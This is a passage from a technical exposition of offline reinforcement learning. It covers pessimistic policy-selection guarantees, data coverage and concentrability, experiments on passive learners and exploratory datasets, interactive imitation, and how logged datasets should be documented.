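The loss depends only on how much the learner underestimates the best action. Large uncertainty about the other actions does no harm.

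With long episodes and function approximation, there is no simple count to turn into a margin. The obvious substitute is the error bound for policy evaluation, but it contains the policy's concentrability coefficient, which the learner doesn't know. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) avoids the coefficient in the following way:

1. For each policy $\pi$, keep every candidate value function that roughly satisfies the Bellman equation for $\pi$ on the data.
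2. Take the lowest starting value that any remaining candidate assigns to $\pi$.
3. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

If the data say little about a policy, many candidates remain, and the lowest of their values is probably very low.

In Jiang and Xie's version of the guarantee, the data are $n$ independent transitions, $\Pi$ is the set of policies under consideration, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

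$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi}\ln(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $J$ is a policy's value, $\pi$ is any policy in $\Pi$ that meets the conditions below, and $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. Four times as much data halves the error, and a coefficient four times as large doubles it.

The comparison policy does not have to be the best one. Suppose the error would be 0.1 points for a coefficient of 1. If the best policy is worth 6 points and has a coefficient of 100, the error is 1 point and the learned policy is worth at least 5. If another policy is worth 5.5 points and has a coefficient of 4, the error is only 0.2 points and the learned policy is worth at least 5.3. The better bound holds even if no one knows which comparison gives it.

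The guarantee requires the function class to contain the value function of every policy in $\Pi$ and to be Bellman complete for the comparison policy. The first condition rules out the example with two hidden groups, where the class contained $Q^*$ but not the value functions of other policies.

Searching through all policies is impractical, so Jiang and Xie also describe an iterative algorithm that starts with random actions. Each iteration computes the lowest plausible value function for the current policy, then shifts probability towards actions with higher values under that function. With linear functions, computing the value function is a convex problem that standard software can solve. The algorithm returns a mixture of policies, and the user draws one at random for each episode.

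### Conditions that the data can't confirm

If the data cover only poor policies, the learned policy can be poor even when the guarantee holds. The guarantee concerns averages, so it doesn't rule out disastrous individual episodes, and it assumes that the environment hasn't changed since the data were collected. It can also require a lot of data. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.9$, a coefficient of 3.3, 5,000 candidate functions, 5,000 policies and $\delta=0.05$, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 point out of a possible 10 takes about 660,000 transitions, ignoring the constant.

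More importantly, a user can't verify that the conditions hold. The coefficient depends on which states a policy would reach, and therefore on transition probabilities that may be unknown where the data are thin. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* says that Bellman completeness can rarely be checked in practice. It recommends testing on held-out data whether errors in the Bellman equation grow with the horizon, and not using a policy if its estimated coverage is poor. These checks can expose a bad function class or an obvious gap in coverage, but passing them doesn't prove that the estimates are right for untried actions.

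A finite coefficient isn't always necessary, because a restrictive function class can carry information from one pair to another. Suppose the doctors treated every second-visit patient in poor condition, and half of those in good condition. The policy of always waiting then has an infinite coefficient. In the additive model, however, the value of waiting in poor condition follows from the three recorded pairs: $2+15-16=1$, which is correct. Jiang and Xie give a coefficient for linear classes that takes this into account,

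$$\bar\phi_\pi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar\phi_\pi,$$

where $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector under the policy and $\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data. For always waiting, it is only about 13 at the second visit.

But suppose untreated patients in poor condition develop complications, and waiting is really worth −20. The data would be the same, and the estimate would still be 1. Trusting the estimate for an untried action therefore means trusting the function class to extrapolate correctly.

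Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making*, take this idea further. They ask how well a candidate's squared error on the data limits its average error under the target policy $\pi$. For a single decision, with true reward function $f^*$ and data from behaviour policy $\pi_b$, their condition is

$$\big(\mathbb E_\pi[f^*-f]\big)^{2\rho}\le C\,\mathbb E_{\pi_b}\big[(f^*-f)^2\big]\quad\text{for every candidate } f.$$

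This can hold even if the two policies have no actions in common. A larger exponent $\rho$ means that errors on the data shrink faster than errors under the target policy, so learning is slower. The best possible error bound shrinks as $n^{-1/(2\rho)}$, so at $\rho=2$, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. The condition depends on $f^*$, so it identifies which problems are learnable, but a user can't use it to certify a particular log.

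It is also unclear how much whole episodes help a pessimistic learner. Che knew of no result for episodes that cover only one good policy when the class represents the values of all policies. He suspects that a learner could succeed in this case by using sums over several recorded steps, as Tkachuk and colleagues do.

### Two learners with the same data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether data that are good for one learner are also good for another. They trained pairs of networks that were identical except for their random starting weights. In each pair, the active agent played an Atari game and learned from its experience. The passive agent trained on the same batches of transitions in the same order, but never chose an action during training.

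The passive agents generally did much worse than the active agents across 57 games. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, on average. Missing links can't explain this, since both agents had the same data. The active agent did better because its mistakes led to new data that corrected them, while the passive agent's did not.

Several variations, mostly on four games, narrow down the cause:

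- Giving the passive agent the active agent's own regression targets closed only a small part of the gap. Errors passed back from later steps therefore make the problem worse but don't seem to be its main source.
- In another test, the passive agent began as an exact copy of a trained agent and learned from new data that the original, now frozen, continued to generate. Its performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games. The same happened when it learned from observed returns instead of estimated values.
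- More random actions in the data helped, and so did a larger store of past transitions.
- When 10–20% of the training data came from the passive agent's own play, the gap shrank substantially. At 50% it disappeared.

Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution. The evidence comes mainly from one family of methods with no protection against extrapolation error, so the conjecture is less well supported for pessimistic methods.

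### Changing how the data are collected

Three months later, in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) got good results from an unprotected method by giving it more varied data. In their procedure, ExORL, an exploring agent collects transitions without rewards, the researchers label them with rewards for a chosen task, and an offline method learns from the labelled data. They compared nine ways of exploring, including purely random actions, and five learning methods on simulated robots. Most datasets had a million transitions.

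TD3, a method designed for online learning, usually beat three methods designed for offline use. On four tasks with a walking robot, TD3's average performance was 106% higher with exploratory data than with data from an agent that had learned only to stand. On new tasks, TD3 did nearly as well when only 25% of the data was exploratory as when all of it was.

More exploration did not always improve learning. A robot arm learned best from random actions because the exploring agents spent too much time outside the useful part of its workspace. These results are also evidence against a strong reading of Ostrovski and colleagues' conjecture, although the conjecture concerns training indefinitely and TD3 trained for only 500,000 updates.

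*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates the variety of the data from the quality of the recorded behaviour. It measures variety by the number of distinct state-action pairs, relative to a reference dataset of the same size. It measures quality by the average return, on a scale from a random policy to an expert. The experiment used six environments and five kinds of behaviour, each combination repeated five times, which gave 150 datasets. Training nine algorithms on each dataset with five random seeds produced 6,750 policies.

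Imitation worked well only when the recorded behaviour was good. Unconstrained deep Q-networks needed varied data, while methods that stay close to the recorded behaviour did well with either good behaviour or varied data. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) also reports that deep Q-networks needed varied data even when the recorded behaviour was good, but a pessimistic method did not.

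The 6,750 results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tested each policy in the environment at intervals during training and reported its best result. Someone with only logged data can't choose when to stop training that way. All six environments were also deterministic.

Later work tested the same two measures in other settings. In games with very many agents, *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024) found that variety predicted performance better than quality did, except at the extremes. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) reports that variety also mattered more in factory scheduling, where a method could learn from random schedules. It attributes this partly to special features of scheduling: the step rewards match the final objective exactly, and every schedule for a given problem takes the same number of steps.

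The scheduling paper also cautions that neither measure shows whether there are enough data near the states that a good policy uses. For example, a random policy's log of the ten-position lock can contain every action at the first five positions and nothing from the last five. The log would score fairly well on a count of distinct pairs, although it doesn't show how to open the lock. Even adequate coverage doesn't guarantee success in practice, as Park and colleagues' billion-transition experiments showed for long tasks.

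### A noisy expert makes an easy benchmark

Xiao and colleagues object that benchmark data mostly come from noisy versions of near-optimal policies. They also cite earlier criticism that benchmarks fail to compare the learned policy with the same near-optimal policy without the noise.

If an expert picks the right action at each position of the lock 90% of the time, only 35% of the recorded episodes open it. A program that copies the most common action at each position opens it every time. The program scores almost three times as high as the recorded behaviour, but it does so only by removing the noise, without needing to estimate long-term value.

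ExORL supports part of this criticism because changing the data source changed which algorithms did best. It doesn't show that exploratory data are more realistic. Hospital records, for example, come from neither an exploratory agent nor an expert policy with occasional random actions. Testing on several kinds of logged data is therefore more informative than averaging results over one benchmark.

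### When imitation needs fresh interaction

The number of mistakes an imitation-trained policy makes can grow with the square of the episode length, because one mistake leads the policy to unfamiliar states where it makes more. Researchers call this compounding error, and for a long time it was the main argument for letting the learner query the expert for the right action in those states.

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 result by Foster and others that the apparent advantage of on-policy interaction disappears if the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately. They then study a learner that can represent the expert's value function but perhaps not the policy, which could happen if the expert chooses among equally good actions in a complicated way.

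Suppose each patient has one of 1,000 equally common conditions. For each condition, one drug sends the patient to ward 1 and another to ward 2, and the learner knows no pattern linking conditions to drugs. The expert can cure patients in either ward, so both drugs have the same value, but the expert always picks the drug that leads to ward 1. In ward 2, one of two treatments works, and the learner can't tell which from the log.

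After 100 recorded patients, about 90% of the conditions are still missing from the log. The learner has to guess the drug for these conditions, so about 45% of its patients end up in ward 2, where it also has to guess the treatment. On average, about 23% of all patients get the wrong treatment. Getting this below 1% would take about 3,200 recorded patients. But if the learner can query the expert once about a patient in ward 2, it can treat everyone correctly.

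Viano and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. Even with two steps and two candidate value functions, an offline imitator can need a number of expert episodes proportional to the number of states divided by $\varepsilon$. Their interactive algorithm, OVI, avoids this. It learns the policy one step at a time:

1. Run the policy learned so far up to the current step, and ask the expert for an action in each state it reaches.
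2. Find the candidate value function under which the expert's actions look best compared with the learner's.
3. Shift the learner towards actions to which that function gives high values, and return to step 2.
4. After enough rounds, average the resulting policies and move on to the next step.

If no candidate makes the expert look much better than the learner, then neither does the true value function. The number of questions to the expert is at most of order

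$$\frac{H^5R^4\ln(A)\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $R$ is the largest possible return. It doesn't depend on the number of states. Interaction isn't a cure for every gap in the learner's knowledge, though. If the learner knows only the reward function, the number of rounds can again grow with the number of states.

The experiments used four simulated control tasks and an expert network with 64 units in each of two layers. The learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. With 64 units per layer, ordinary imitation and DAgger, an older interactive method, did well, but both got worse as the networks shrank. A simplified version of OVI did best at every size and still performed well with two units per layer.

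In this setting, the learner sees no rewards and the data contain only the expert's behaviour, so the lower bound doesn't apply to a log that includes rewards and a variety of actions. It does show that two actions can be equally good for an expert that knows what to do after either one, but not for a learner that doesn't.

### Ways to fill the gaps

If the existing log isn't enough, there are three main ways to get better data. The ten-position lock, with four actions per position, gives an idea of how much data collection they require.

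| Remedy | What it requires | Cost for the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Broader collection | Permission to explore | At most 31 episodes, if each action can depend on earlier results |
| Chosen resets | A simulator, or control over the starting state | About 171 random transitions on average |
| Limited online phase | Permission to try the learned policy and revise it | At most 7 episodes, if the log already shows the right action at eight positions |

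Broader collection is the best choice when the same data will serve many tasks. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, exploring a small environment without rewards takes more data than learning one task, by a factor of the number of states, but the resulting data can be used with any reward function. The exploration has to adapt to what it finds, because even a nearly optimal fixed policy can collect data poorly.

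Resetting a system to chosen states can provide data on states that a policy would almost never visit. This is useful for robots and simulators, but researchers can't set a patient's condition at will. Resets can also produce over-coverage, which has the consequences that Foster and colleagues illustrate with decoys. Letting each run continue for several steps and marking which states were chosen keeps information that separate transitions would lose.

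A limited online phase collects data in the states that the learned policy visits. The tandem experiments suggest that a modest share of such data can help a great deal. Even a phase too short for much learning provides a direct estimate of the policy's value.

Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, consider old data from a somewhat different environment, such as sales records for an earlier product. Simply pooling the old and new data can cause a permanent bias. Their algorithm keeps one estimate based only on new data and another based on both, and uses whichever is more reliable. Its total loss over $K$ online episodes is never much worse than that of a purely online method, which grows as $\sqrt K$, and can be much smaller if the old data are plentiful, varied and from a similar enough environment.

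The safeguard requires a known upper limit on how much the environment has changed, which the old data alone can't provide. Zhang and Sinclair also find pessimism less useful in the offline phase when an online phase follows. Avoiding uncertain actions makes sense when a policy must be deployed without further learning, but a learner that can still collect data may benefit from trying them.

### What a dataset's users need to know

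*Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) recommends describing a dataset by statistics such as the distribution of episode lengths, the highest reward and the coverage of states and actions. A user can calculate most of these later but often cannot recover facts about the collection process, so the collector should record those facts at the time.

Each transition needs an episode identifier and a step number so that users can reconstruct each trajectory. A policy identifier, such as a code for the doctor, lets users distinguish a mixture of policies from a single stochastic policy. The record should also state how episodes began and whether anyone chose the starting states.

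**Action probabilities.** Importance sampling needs the probability of each action at the moment of the decision and the information the decision was based on. Small errors in these probabilities multiply across the steps of an episode. If the logged probability is 50% instead of 55% at every step, the weight of a 20-step episode is wrong by a factor of 6.7.

The data should show whether each episode ended or was truncated, meaning that recording stopped before the episode ended. Suppose a process earns 1 point per step forever and $\gamma=0.99$, so its value is 100. If recording stops after 100 steps and the learner treats this as the end of the episode, it calculates a starting value of about 63. If recording stops after 500 steps, it calculates about 99, which is why, as Jiang and Xie note, truncating a sufficiently long episode does little harm.

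Filtering records by state and action changes how often each pair appears, but not what follows it. Filtering them by outcome changes the apparent effects of the actions. In the treatment example, half of the patients in poor condition recover with treatment and 10% recover without it. If the hospital loses half of the records of patients who stayed ill, these rates appear to be 67% and 18%. More data with the same omission would not correct them, so the dataset's documentation has to state which episodes are missing and why.
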